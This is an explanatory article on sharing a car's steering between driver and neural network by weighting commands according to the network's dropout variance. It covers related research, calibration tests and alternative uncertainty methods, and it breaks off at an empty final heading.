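# Blending human and automated steering by the network's uncertainty

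## What does it mean for a driver and a computer to steer together?

Uncertainty-weighted steering shares the steering of a car between its driver and a neural network, a program that learns from recorded driving to turn camera images into steering commands. The driver and the network each produce a command many times a second, and a controller steers the car by a weighted average of the two. The more widely the network's answers for the scene ahead vary, the more weight the controller gives the driver's command. *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (Amini, Soleimany and colleagues, 2018), a short paper from MIT, proposed the rule. The method draws on deep learning and on much older research into how people and automation divide a task.

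### Sharing a task and trading it

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) distinguished sharing control, where a person and a computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading control, where they work on it at different times. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) applies this distinction to cars. A driver who switches on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front, trades control of speed to the computer. Automatic emergency braking also trades control, but the computer initiates the trade. Lane-keeping assistance shares control when it nudges the steering wheel while the driver's hands are on it. A driver who uses cruise control and lane-keeping together trades control of speed while sharing control of steering.

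People often use "shared control" more loosely than this, for almost any imperfect automation with a person present. de Winter and colleagues prefer a narrower definition, in which the person and the automation carry out one task together and either could, under the right conditions, do it alone. A warning buzzer doesn't qualify because only the driver acts. Nor does the flight computer of an aerodynamically unstable military aircraft, because no pilot could keep the aircraft flying without it. A steering network does qualify, at least on roads where it can hold a lane unaided.

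Shared control comes in two main forms. In haptic shared control the automation applies torque to the steering wheel that the driver holds. The steering wheel and the road wheels stay coupled, so the driver feels the automation's command as a push and can give way to it or resist. In input mixing, a computer reads the driver's command, combines it with the automation's, and sends the result to the wheels. A driver who asks for 10 degrees may then get 7. The uncertainty-weighted average is input mixing. (Whether sharing suits cars better than trading is another matter, and de Winter and colleagues disagree about it among themselves.)

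### Parallel autonomy

Amini and colleagues called their weighted average a "parallel autonomy" strategy. The phrase came from the Toyota Research Institute, which funded the work. Its chief executive, Gill Pratt, explained the idea in a talk that the institute published as *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt Delivers Keynote at 2016 GPU Technology Conference* (2016), using the example of a parent teaching a child golf. In series autonomy, one person commands and the other executes, as when the parent tells the child where to hit the ball. In parallel autonomy, their efforts add up, as when both hold the club and swing together.

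For cars, Pratt called the series version a chauffeur and the parallel version a guardian angel. A chauffeur has to handle every situation on the route, so nobody can deploy one until it works almost perfectly. A guardian angel runs in the background while a person drives, and Pratt expected it to intervene far less than 1 percent of the time with a normal driver. It has to meet a lower standard, which is to do no harm. Pratt's example was anti-lock brakes, which don't guarantee that a driver will avoid an accident but shouldn't make one worse.

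At MIT, Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, in *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*, reduced the idea to two principles. The commands that reach the car should stay as close as possible to the driver's, and the probability of a collision should stay below a set threshold. They wrote this as an optimisation problem that a computer solves again and again as the car moves:

$$\min_{u}\; J_h(u, u_H) + J_t(u) \quad \text{subject to the collision limits}$$

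*u* is a planned sequence of steering and acceleration commands, and *u_H* is the driver's current input. The first term, *J_h*, grows as the plan departs from that input. The second, *J_t*, covers goals such as smoothness and progress along the lane. Safety is a constraint, so the system can't choose a plan that breaks the collision limit, whatever the driver asks for. Schwarting and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, and they assumed that the system already had the road boundaries, the positions of other vehicles and a forecast of their movements.

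*A Parallel Autonomy Research Platform*, by Naser, Dorhout and colleagues, describes the physical counterpart, a converted 2015 Toyota Prius V. The team spliced into the cables between the car's sensors and its electronic control units so that a circuit board could read the driver's inputs and send imitation sensor signals in their place. The car could run in manual mode, in full autonomy, or in parallel autonomy. Its first shared controller was crude. If the driver's steering angle strayed too far from the recommended one, the system took over until the car was again steering towards its path. By Sheridan and Verplank's definition, this is trading control rather than sharing it, even if each trade lasts only a moment. "Parallel autonomy" is therefore an aim (prevent accidents, otherwise leave the driver alone) that engineers can pursue by either sharing or trading control.

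Naser and colleagues also argued that a parallel system that is uncertain about the right action can always do nothing, and should then be no worse than the driver alone. This holds only if the system has a reliable measure of its uncertainty. Amini, Paull and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Steering Bounds for Parallel Autonomous Systems*, explicitly required the automation to output a degree of certainty along with its command, which the steering networks of the time did not do.

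### What a steering network puts out

The best-known of those networks came from the chip maker NVIDIA. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network to turn the pixels from a forward-facing camera into a steering command. "End to end" means that one network does the whole task, with no separate programs to find lane markings or plan a path.

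Bojarski and colleagues trained the network on single frames from about 72 hours of human driving, each paired with the driver's steering command at that moment. They recorded the command as 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres, because a straight road has an infinite radius, which is awkward for a network to output. The value 1/*r* instead passes through zero between left turns (negative) and right turns (positive). Training reduced the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the network's commands and the drivers'. A network trained only on images from well-centred cars has no examples of recovery and slowly drifts off the road, so the team added shifted and rotated images, with commands that would bring the car back to its proper position in two seconds.

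On a typical drive between two New Jersey towns, the test car steered itself about 98 percent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

But the network outputs only one number, a turning radius. Bojarski and colleagues looked inside the network as it processed pictures of an unpaved road and a forest with no road. The early layers traced the outline of the road in the first picture but showed mostly noise in the second. The final layer computes a turning radius in both cases, so a controller would receive an ordinary-looking command for the forest, with nothing to mark it as worthless.

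The network is trained to minimize squared error, which is smallest when its output matches the average of what drivers did in similar scenes. That average can be the same whether the drivers all did nearly the same thing or very different things, and you cannot tell which from a single number. Amini and colleagues write that such networks "lack a definitive measure of associated confidence".

### Mean, variance and two kinds of uncertainty

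One remedy is to obtain several steering values for the same image and look at how far they spread. If a network gives *T* values *f₁* to *f_T* for one image, their mean and variance are

$$\bar{f} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t^2 - \bar{f}^{\,2}$$

The mean of the network's predicted angles is the steering command, and their variance measures the uncertainty. Suppose a network predicts steering-wheel angles of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 degrees for one right-hand bend, and −3, 1, 5, 9 and 13 degrees for another. The mean is 5 degrees both times, so a network with a single output would give the same command for both bends. The variance is 0.4 square degrees for the first bend and 32 for the second, where one of the angles points left.

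The second bend might produce such a spread for two reasons. Perhaps snow covers it, and the training recordings contain hardly any snow. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little relevant data, and recording a few weeks of winter driving would reduce it. Or the recordings may contain plenty of bends like this one, but drivers took them differently, or low sun washed out the camera image. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or real ambiguity in the situation, and more recordings would not remove it. *Learning Steering Bounds*, by Amini and colleagues, gives a clear example of ambiguity, a junction where the driver can turn only left or right. Both turns are correct, and more data would not show which one this driver wants.

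The cause of the spread can't be determined from the figure of 32 alone, and different ways of producing the spread capture different kinds of uncertainty. Amini, Soleimany and colleagues wanted to measure epistemic uncertainty, which should be higher where training data is scarce. In their recorded driving data, the variance rose on tighter turns, where they also had fewer training examples. That fits the theory, though tight turns are also harder than straight roads in other ways.

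### The blending equation

Write *u_N* for the network's command, *u_H* for the driver's, and *w* for the human weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the driver's share. The command that goes to the car is

$$u = (1-w)\,u_N + w\,u_H$$

Suppose the network's command is 4 degrees and the driver's is 10. With *w* = 0, which is full automation, the car steers 4 degrees and the driver has no influence. With *w* = 1, which is manual driving, it steers 10 degrees. In fixed-weight sharing, an engineer sets *w* to a constant value. If that value is 0.5, the car steers 7 degrees in this example, and it always steers halfway between the two commands, whatever the road looks like.

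A rearrangement shows how much the driver gives up:

$$u_H - u = (1-w)(u_H - u_N)$$

The steering angle differs from the driver's command by the network's share multiplied by the disagreement between the driver and the network, so the share has no effect when they agree. Even a small share can matter if the disagreement is large. For example, if they differ by 60 degrees and the network's share is a tenth, the steering is 6 degrees away from what the driver asked for.

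The same equation also covers trading, in which control switches between person and machine. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (Oh, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a study with a simulated robot arm, describes this switching as blending with a step function, so that *w* jumps between 0 and 1. It classes methods like Schwarting's separately, as indirect blending, because an optimisation produces the final command and nobody sets a weight.

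The controller that Amini, Paull and colleagues tested on a Prius on a test track also changes *w* in a step, but a gentler one. Their network predicts ranges of safe steering angles. While the driver's angle is within those ranges, *w* is 1 and the driver steers alone. If it falls outside them, *w* drops to one half and the nearest safe angle replaces *u_N*. This is a form of Pratt's guardian angel. A weight that rises with the network's variance has the opposite default. On a clear, familiar road the variance is low, so *w* is close to 0 and the network does most of the steering, even when the driver is doing nothing wrong. Both controllers are called parallel autonomy, but only the first follows the principle of minimal intervention.

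The general form of the equation comes from research on remotely operated robot arms. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) divide assistance into predicting what the user wants and arbitration, the rule for weighting that prediction against the user's own input. In an earlier summary, *Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) write the blend with the machine's share as the variable, which is 1 − *w* here, and argue that methods as different as force fields and automatic grasping can all be described as ways of setting that share. In *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), who also worked with a robot arm, distinguish shares that stay fixed, shares that move between a few set levels, and shares that vary continuously, as they do in uncertainty-weighted steering.

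Dragan and Srinivasa concluded from their user study that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user. People wanted strong assistance on tasks that were very hard to do by hand, and weak assistance when the robot had predicted their goal wrongly. The second finding applies only partly to cars. In the robot-arm work, the machine's command is a prediction of what this particular user is trying to do, so high confidence means the prediction is probably right. A steering network like NVIDIA's predicts what the drivers in its training data would have done with the same view of the road, so its variance can be very low even when the person at the wheel is trying to pull over.

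## How does the controller use the network's variance to blend two commands?

For each camera frame, the controller needs three numbers: the driver's command, the network's command and the human weight. The driver's command comes from the steering wheel. The other two come from the network, which runs several times on the same frame, each time with a different random part switched off. The average of its outputs is the network's command, and their variance, multiplied by a constant, is the human weight. The project's web page, MIT CSAIL's *A Parallel Autonomy System*, lists the method among the papers of a 2017 workshop on Bayesian deep learning, which tries to attach probabilities to what a neural network has learned.

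### One frame in, one number out

The network has five convolutional layers followed by four fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image and records how strongly the image matches each filter at each position. One filter might respond to edges that slope to the left, and its responses form a grid called a feature map. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps. Every filter in this network is 5 by 5, and in alternate layers the filters move two positions at a time, which halves the width and height of the maps. In the fully connected layers, every unit receives all the values from the layer before. These layers get smaller until the last one outputs a single number.

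That number is the inverse turning radius, 1/*r*, as in the NVIDIA network. A value of 0.01 per metre means a bend with a 100-metre radius, and 0.02 means a sharper bend with a 50-metre radius. Amini and colleagues also trained their network to minimize mean squared error. They used over 7 hours (500 gigabytes) of driving, recorded in a converted Toyota Prius on many types of road and in varied weather. NVIDIA had about ten times as many hours. The trained network was fast enough to run in real time on a computer in the car.

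### Many answers for the same frame

Dropout began as a way to improve training. For each training example, the computer sets randomly chosen units to zero, so the network can't come to depend on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, so each run on the same image uses a different random subset of the network's units and gives a slightly different answer. Amini and colleagues kept each unit with a probability of 0.9 in the convolutional layers and 0.5 in the fully connected layers.

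The thinned networks should agree on familiar roads because training pushed all of them towards the same commands there. If the recordings contain no snow, training has not done this for snowy roads, and the networks' commands can differ.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave this intuition a mathematical basis. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of one fixed set. (These have nothing to do with the human weight.) To make a prediction, you average over all the sets of weights that fit the training data, counting each by its probability:

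$$q(Y \mid X) = \int P(Y \mid X, W)\, q(W)\, dW$$

*X* is the image, *Y* the steering command and *W* a set of weights. The exact distribution over *W* is too complicated to compute for a large network, so *q(W)* approximates it. Gal and Ghahramani proved that ordinary dropout training fits such an approximation for a Bayesian model called a deep Gaussian process. Each random pattern of dropped units is a draw from *q(W)*. Amini and colleagues draw *T* patterns and run the network once with each. The mean of the *T* outputs is *u_N*, and their variance is Var.

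Gal and Ghahramani tried the idea on measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii. They trained networks on the earlier part of the record and had them predict values well beyond it. With dropout turned off, a network gave a senseless value for a distant date, with no sign of a problem. With Monte Carlo dropout, the prediction was still bad, but the answers varied widely. Uncertainty-weighted steering needs roughly this behavior. The network can predict the wrong command for an unfamiliar road, as long as its variance is high enough to give the driver most of the steering.

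Their formula for the variance has one term that the steering paper's lacks, a constant 1/*τ* for noise in the data. If Amini and colleagues had included it, the driver's share would have been at least *κ*/*τ* on every road, where *κ* is the constant that turns variance into weight. Without it, the driver's share can fall almost to zero on a road where the passes agree.

The number of passes also affects the variance estimate, but Amini and colleagues don't state how many they used. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 to draw smooth plots and found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. The passes are independent, so a computer with enough parallel hardware can run them all in the time it takes to run one.

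Ten passes may be enough for a plot but too few for a steering controller. If the network's outputs follow a bell curve, a variance estimated from *T* passes has a relative standard error of about √(2/(*T* − 1)), which is 47 percent for 10 passes and 14 percent for 100. With 10 passes, the driver's share could easily change by half between two nearly identical frames, only because the computer dropped different units.

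### Why drop whole feature maps?

Standard dropout deletes values in a feature map independently of one another, which works poorly in convolutional layers. Neighbouring values are usually similar because a feature such as the edge of a road runs through many adjacent pixels. When dropout deletes one value, the next layer still receives almost the same information from the neighbouring values.

Tompson, Goroshin and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks*, ran into this problem with a network that finds people's elbows, wrists and other joints in photographs. Standard dropout slowed training and didn't stop the network from overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of its training examples. They replaced it with spatial dropout, which randomly keeps or deletes each feature map as a whole. This worked better, especially on their smaller dataset of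 about 4,000 training images. *DropBlock* (2018) describes a compromise that deletes square patches of a map, and it gives the same explanation for why deleting single values does so little.

In a simplified example, a 5-by-5 filter adds up 25 equal values from one feature map, and each value has a 0.9 probability of being kept. Element-wise dropout removes about 2 or 3 of the 25 values each time, and the standard deviation of the sum is 7 percent of its mean. Spatial dropout keeps or removes all 25 together, which raises the standard deviation to 33 percent of the mean. Spatial dropout therefore disturbs the next layer five times as much at the same probability of deletion.

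Tompson and colleagues used spatial dropout only during training. Amini and colleagues also used it afterwards, to produce the *T* answers. They justified this by calling spatial dropout a special case of element-wise dropout, with the added condition that all values in a map are kept or dropped together. This argument is a bit loose, because element-wise dropout chooses independently for each value and the condition removes that independence. But Gal and Ghahramani had already noted that their interpretation extends to other kinds of dropout, each with its own *q(W)* and its own uncertainty estimates. So the spatial version can be legitimate without being a special case, though it need not give the same variance as element-wise dropout.

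### What the recorded drives showed

Amini and colleagues trained one network with each kind of dropout and compared them on recorded driving. Training converged faster with spatial dropout.

Scarce data may not be the only reason the variance rose on sharp turns. Dropout multiplies values inside the network by zero or one, so it can change a large output more than a small one, and the outputs are large on sharp turns. The team could have checked by retraining the network with more examples of turns. If the variance on turns then fell, scarcity would have been at least part of the explanation. NVIDIA's engineers did add frames of curves to their training data, because the network was otherwise biased towards driving straight.

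They also gave each network a score, the average over the test data of

$$\frac{y - u_N}{\mathrm{Var}}$$

where *y* is the driver's actual command. The score is meant to punish a network for being wrong while its variance is low. Spatial dropout scored 1.74 and element-wise dropout 2.67, so the spatial version did better by about a third.

These figures are hard to interpret. The error is in 1/metre and the variance in 1/metre², so the score is in metres and changes with the unit of length. If curvature were measured per kilometre, the scores would be 0.00174 and 0.00267. The spatial network would still have the better score, but the number 1.74 has no meaning on its own. It is also suspiciously low. If a network's errors are about as large as its standard deviation, the score is roughly one divided by that standard deviation, so a score of 1.74 would imply a standard deviation of 0.57 per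 metre. That corresponds to a turning radius of less than 2 metres, which no ordinary car can manage. Perhaps the team rescaled the outputs first, or perhaps errors to the left cancelled errors to the right, because the published formula has no absolute value.

A network can also get a lower score without steering any better, since doubling the variance everywhere would halve the score. Amini and colleagues describe the spatial network's uncertainty estimates as "tighter", which suggests that its advantage came from smaller errors, but they don't report the errors and variances separately. This score can't be used to determine whether the variance is a good guide to the error in general.

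### From variance to steering

The rule for the weight takes one line:

$$w = \kappa\,\mathrm{Var}$$

The controller then puts this weight into the blending equation.

Amini and colleagues write *σ* for the weight *w*, which is the variance times a constant. Because *σ* usually stands for the standard deviation, an engineer could mistakenly use the standard deviation of the steering values as the weight. In the first example below, that would give the driver about a thousandth of the steering.

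The engineer tunes the constant *κ*. Since *w* has no unit and the variance is in 1/metre², *κ* must be in square metres, and a large value may only reflect the choice of unit. A *κ* of 100,000 when curvature is measured per metre is the same as 0.1 when it is measured per kilometre.

Say *κ* is 100,000 and the driver steers 0.020 per metre, a 50-metre bend. Five passes of the network give 0.010, 0.012, 0.011, 0.013 and 0.009. Their mean is 0.011 and their variance is 0.000002, so

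$$w = 100{,}000 \times 0.000002 = 0.2$$

$$u = 0.8 \times 0.011 + 0.2 \times 0.020 = 0.0128$$

The car turns with a radius of 78 metres. The network alone would have turned it with a radius of 91 metres, so the driver has tightened the turn a little, but much less than they asked for.

Now suppose the road is less familiar and the passes give 0, 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and −0.01. The mean is 0.01, close to what it was before. But the answers lie ten times as far from their mean, which makes the variance a hundred times as large, 0.0002. The weight is now 20, and

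$$u = -19 \times 0.01 + 20 \times 0.020 = 0.21$$

This is a turn with a radius of less than 5 metres, about ten times as sharp as the driver wanted. The result is no longer an average of the two commands, because the formula starts at the network's command and moves 20 times the distance to the driver's, far past both.

The formula can steer the wrong way even when the two commands nearly agree. If the driver steers 0.009 in this second scene, both commands are gentle right turns, but the formula gives −0.01, a left turn.

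The remedy is to cap the weight at 1:

$$w = \min(1,\ \kappa\,\mathrm{Var})$$

In the second scene the driver then has full control, and the car follows the 50-metre bend. The weight needs no lower limit because a variance is never negative. Amini and colleagues don't include a cap in their formula, but they call *κ* a "tunable threshold parameter", so they may have had one in mind. With the cap, *κ* sets the threshold at which the driver takes over completely, a standard deviation of 1/√*κ*, or about 0.0032 per metre here. At half that standard deviation the driver's share is a quarter, because the weight depends on the square. Other functions would make the handover more gradual or more abrupt.

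They also write that *κ* depends on the drop probability, which makes sense because dropping more units should spread the answers more. The effect may be small, though. When Gal and Ghahramani compared drop probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 in one of their carbon dioxide networks, the spreads differed at first but were almost the same by the end of training. The type of unit mattered more in their tests. With ReLU units, whose output can grow without limit, the spread kept growing with distance from the data, while with tanh units, whose output levels off, it stayed bounded. If the variance is bounded, a *κ* that is too small would leave the network with some of the steering however strange the road became.

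### Has anyone driven with it?

Amini and colleagues state the rule but report no driving trial of it in a car or simulator. Their results all come from running the network on recorded data, where no driver responds to the blended command and the command doesn't affect the car's path.

No later demonstration of the blend by the group has been found either. Amini gave a talk on the work at NVIDIA's GTC conference in 2018. The outline in the course catalogue Class Central, *Learning Steering for Parallel Autonomy*, goes from element-wise and spatial dropout to "Training Results" and then the summary, with no driving test of the blend. In the abstract of the master's thesis *Robust end-to-end learning for autonomous vehicles*, Amini (2018) includes dropout sampling among the methods and writes that the algorithms controlled a car on real roads, and also while sharing control with a person. This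 could cover the variance rule, but it more likely refers to the group's other controller, which uses steering bounds and doesn't set the weight by dropout variance. Amini and colleagues did test that controller with drivers on a track. In the abstract of the doctoral thesis *End-to-end Learning for Robust Decision Making*, Amini (2022) still lists estimating uncertainty as a goal, but for autonomous systems that meet unexpected events, and doesn't mention blending with a driver.

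*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018) also applies dropout to a network that steers from camera images, but its system alerts an operator when uncertainty crosses a threshold instead of blending the commands.

*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) describes a closer relative of the steering rule, for a robot. The machine's share, 1 − *w*, depends on two estimates. One comes from the uncertainty of the network that moves the robot, much as in the steering rule. The other is the system's confidence in its estimate of the person's goal, which a steering network's variance doesn't measure.

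## Can the network's variance be trusted as a measure of its error?

The steering rule works only if the network's variance is high when its error is large. If *y* is the right command, the average squared error of the individual outputs splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(f_t-y)^2 = \mathrm{Var} + (\bar{f}-y)^2$$

The controller can compute the variance on the road, but it can't compute the last term, the error in the network's command, because *y* is unknown. The equation doesn't require the two terms to rise together, so engineers have to use recorded drives to check whether they do, with the human driver's command in place of *y*.

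### Two tests and a small example

A calibration curve compares the network's uncertainty with its errors. For each frame, an engineer checks whether the driver's command falls within a chosen number of standard deviations of the network's command. If the errors follow a bell curve, it should fall within one standard deviation on 68 percent of frames and within two on 95 percent. The engineer repeats the check for many widths and plots the observed share of frames against the expected share, which gives a diagonal line if the network is perfectly calibrated.

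A rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of frames by variance matches their ranking by error. It is 1 if the two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose three networks make the same errors on five frames but give different standard deviations (SD), all in degrees:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 | Errors within one SD | Rank correlation |
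|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of every network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | | |
| SD, "narrow" network | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 1 |
| SD, "flat" network | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 of 5 | undefined |
| SD, "blind" network | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 of 5 | 0 |

The narrow network is badly calibrated, since every error is ten times the standard deviation the network predicts, but it would work well in the steering rule. With *κ* = 1 per square degree, the driver's share is 16 percent or less on the first four frames and 100 percent on the fifth. The flat network is much better calibrated, but it is useless in the steering rule because the driver's share never changes.

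The blind network looks just as good as the flat one at one standard deviation, but it is the dangerous one because, if *κ* is 0.04, the driver gets full control on frame 4 but only 4 percent of the steering on frame 5, where the error is largest.

This rule depends more on the order of the variances than on their calibration, because *κ* can compensate for a scale error that is the same on every frame. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) draws a similar distinction for networks that label the pixels of driving images. In its tests on corrupted images, calibration scores behaved differently from scores for telling right predictions from wrong ones.

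In practice, predicted probabilities rarely match observed frequencies exactly. *CoSel* (2026) reports results for a system that predicts whether a car's path will lead to a collision in simulated towns. Collisions followed 24 percent of the time when the predicted risk was 35 percent, and 57 percent of the time when it was 75 percent. The system overestimated the risk in this range, which is better than underestimating it.

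Perhaps the most direct evidence on the measure used by the steering rule comes from *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, which used the Udacity driving simulator. The team trained a version of NVIDIA's network with squared error and dropout. They drew its predicted angle on 200 images and judged by eye whether the car would leave the road within about three seconds. A randomly chosen unsafe image had a higher variance than a randomly chosen safe one 64 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

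A second network chose among 200 narrow intervals of steering angle instead of giving one number. The team measured this network's mutual information, which is high when the dropout passes are individually confident but disagree. Mutual information was higher for the unsafe image 77 percent of the time. These networks used element-wise dropout at a rate of 5 percent, so the spatial version might do better or worse, but 64 percent is a weak basis for deciding who steers.

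Dropout uncertainty is better at identifying difficult drives as a whole. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 simulated driving episodes by dropout uncertainty. The agents failed in 1.01 percent of episodes in the least uncertain tenth and 14.96 percent in the most uncertain tenth. The trend is strong, but the agents still succeeded in about 85 percent of the most uncertain episodes, and a steering controller needs a value for each frame rather than for a whole drive.

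### The uncertainty that dropout misses

Suppose half the recorded drivers at a junction steered 10 degrees left and half steered 10 degrees right, so their commands had a variance of 100 square degrees. If the recordings contain many such junctions, every thinned version of the network learns to output the average, about 0 degrees, and the variance between versions is close to zero. Dropout in a network trained on squared error therefore captures none of this aleatoric uncertainty, and the rule gives the driver almost no share of the steering where only the driver knows which way to turn. Gal and Ghahramani's noise term is constant, so it can't single out such junctions.

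To capture aleatoric uncertainty, a network needs a second output for the variance, *s*², alongside its command *μ*. Engineers can train both with the loss

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log s^2$$

The first term pushes *s*² up where errors are large, and the second stops it from growing everywhere. At the junction, *s*² would settle near 100. *LM-X* (2026) uses a loss of this form for robot movements and warns that the result "does not isolate epistemic uncertainty". Training adjusts *s*² only on recorded frames, so its value for a snowy road may be little more than a guess.

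### Ensembles and other Bayesian networks

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. Its variance, like that of dropout, captures mainly epistemic uncertainty. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the two methods in the Udacity simulator. They trained NVIDIA's network on sunny roads, then tested it in rain, snow, fog and darkness. They also tested deliberately faulty networks on sunny roads. Each method had to raise an alarm in the last one to three seconds before the car left the road.

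Dropout with 32 passes caught 92 percent of the failures and an ensemble of five networks caught 94 percent. But only 37 percent of dropout's alarms were correct, compared with 78 percent of the ensemble's. The ensemble was also faster, at 2.5 milliseconds per image on a desktop processor compared with 13.6, because it needed 5 passes instead of 32. Using 128 dropout passes increased the time to 46.9 milliseconds and didn't improve the predictions. A false alarm gives the driver a larger share of the steering than necessary, which may be harmless if they are paying attention.

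In an earlier study, *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) compared dropout with two other ways of approximating a Bayesian network, variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Variational inference learns a bell curve for each weight. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws whole sets of weights according to how well they fit the data, and approaches the exact distribution if it runs long enough. They used the CARLA simulator and trained their networks only in clear weather at noon.

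The team measured confidence as the share of sampled outputs that fell within a set distance of the chosen command. If this share dropped below 0.7, the car slowed and alerted the operator. Below 0.6, it braked and signaled the operator to take over. In a test with a parked car ahead and unfamiliar conditions, these warnings, together with one based on mutual information, raised the estimated probability of staying safe from 0 to 0.90. Under training conditions, the car never stopped to signal for help.

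This is encouraging, but the test was favourable. The team had watched the uncertainty rise near the obstacle in earlier simulated runs and used those runs to set the thresholds. Braking is also easier to get right than blending, since the car doesn't need a good steering command once it has stopped. The measure can take a lot of computation, too. Estimating the share to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence takes 738 samples by Michelmore and colleagues' formula.

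They also measured how safely each network drove through a roundabout in different weather. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in its training conditions. Its overall score fell from 0.87 to 0.58 when the team included rain, while variational inference scored 0.91 across all weathers. These scores measure driving rather than uncertainty, but they show that a network that needs no help on a clear day can soon need it when the weather changes.

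### Uncertainty in a single pass

By 2021 some of the MIT researchers had moved away from sampling, which they considered too expensive for a car's computer. Liu, Amini and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Robust LiDAR-Based End-to-End Navigation*, steered a full-size Toyota Prius with a network that used lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The network estimated its uncertainty by evidential regression, which takes one pass. For each command it outputs four numbers, *γ*, *ν*, *α* and *β*, which describe a distribution over the possible mean *μ* and variance *σ*² of the right command:

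$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\gamma,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\nu}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(\alpha,\beta)$$

The aleatoric part of the variance is the expected noise, *β*/(*α* − 1). The epistemic part is that number divided by *ν*, which works like a count of similar examples. If *β* is 2 and *α* is 3, the aleatoric variance is 1. The epistemic variance is then 0.1 if *ν* is 10, and 10 if *ν* is 0.1. During training, a penalty of |*y* − *γ*|(2*α* + *ν*) discourages high evidence on frames where the network's command is wrong.

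The network predicted steering commands for the car's current position and for points up to several metres ahead. By the time the car reached a point, the controller therefore had several predictions for that point, made from different frames. It averaged them with weights proportional to 1/variance. For example, a prediction of 0.010 with a variance of 1 and one of 0.030 with a variance of 9 would give 0.012.

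Liu and colleagues made the lidar fail every 50 metres. The evidential average, which weights predictions by their variance, performed best because the faulty predictions had high variances and got little weight. An equal average made things worse by spreading each faulty prediction over several later commands. When the team started the car at a bad angle, both averages recovered 89 percent of the time, so the weighting made no difference. The experiment is rare evidence from a real car that uncertainty can set steering weights. However, the blend contained only the network's own predictions, and the team ran each trial just twice on one track.

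In evidential regression, the network outputs the evidence itself, and the penalty applies only to training frames. A broken lidar produced low evidence in this test, but nothing in training guarantees low evidence on a road the network has never seen.

### Measuring familiarity directly

A Gaussian process can measure how well the training data covers an input, without asking whether several networks agree. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, added one to a network that controls a simulated robot arm. It works on the network's features, the list of numbers *z* that the network computes internally for the current input:

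$$u(z) = k(z,z) - k(z,Z)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z)$$

*Z* holds the features of stored training examples, and *k* is a similarity score that is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. *K* holds the similarities between the stored examples, and *λ* is a small constant. With one stored example and a negligible *λ*, the formula becomes 1 − *k*². A similarity of 0.9 then gives an uncertainty of 0.19, and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99.

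The network computes its features anyway, so the extra work is small. One version scored inputs about 50 times faster than an ensemble of two, but it was no better than chance at detecting that the arm's reported position was off by 3 centimetres. The formula doesn't use errors or commands, so it can't show whether the network learned the right response to a familiar scene. It also fails if the network gives a snowy road and a clear one nearly the same features. *Kernel-Based Metrics Learning for Uncertain Opponent Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Racing* (2026) changes how the network learns distances between features, which improved its calibration against a rival car with an unfamiliar driving style.

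Simpler methods measure the distance from the new features to the nearest training examples. Another option is an autoencoder, a separate network that compresses and reconstructs images. It reconstructs images similar to its training images well and others badly, so the reconstruction error serves as a distance.

| Method | Source of the value | Uncertainty it captures | Work per frame | Main blind spot |
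|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Spread of one network's outputs with random units off | Epistemic | Often 10 to 128 passes | Errors common to all the thinned networks |
| Ensemble | Spread across separately trained networks | Epistemic | One pass per network | Errors that come from the shared training data |
| Evidential regression | Extra outputs of the network | Both, as separate numbers | One pass | Unfamiliar inputs that still produce high evidence |
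| Gaussian process on features | Coverage by stored examples | Epistemic | One pass and a comparison with the examples | Differences that the features don't preserve |
| Distance to training data | Nearest examples, or redrawing error | Unfamiliarity, a stand-in for epistemic | A comparison, or a pass of a second network | Errors on familiar inputs |

### What happens in unfamiliar conditions?

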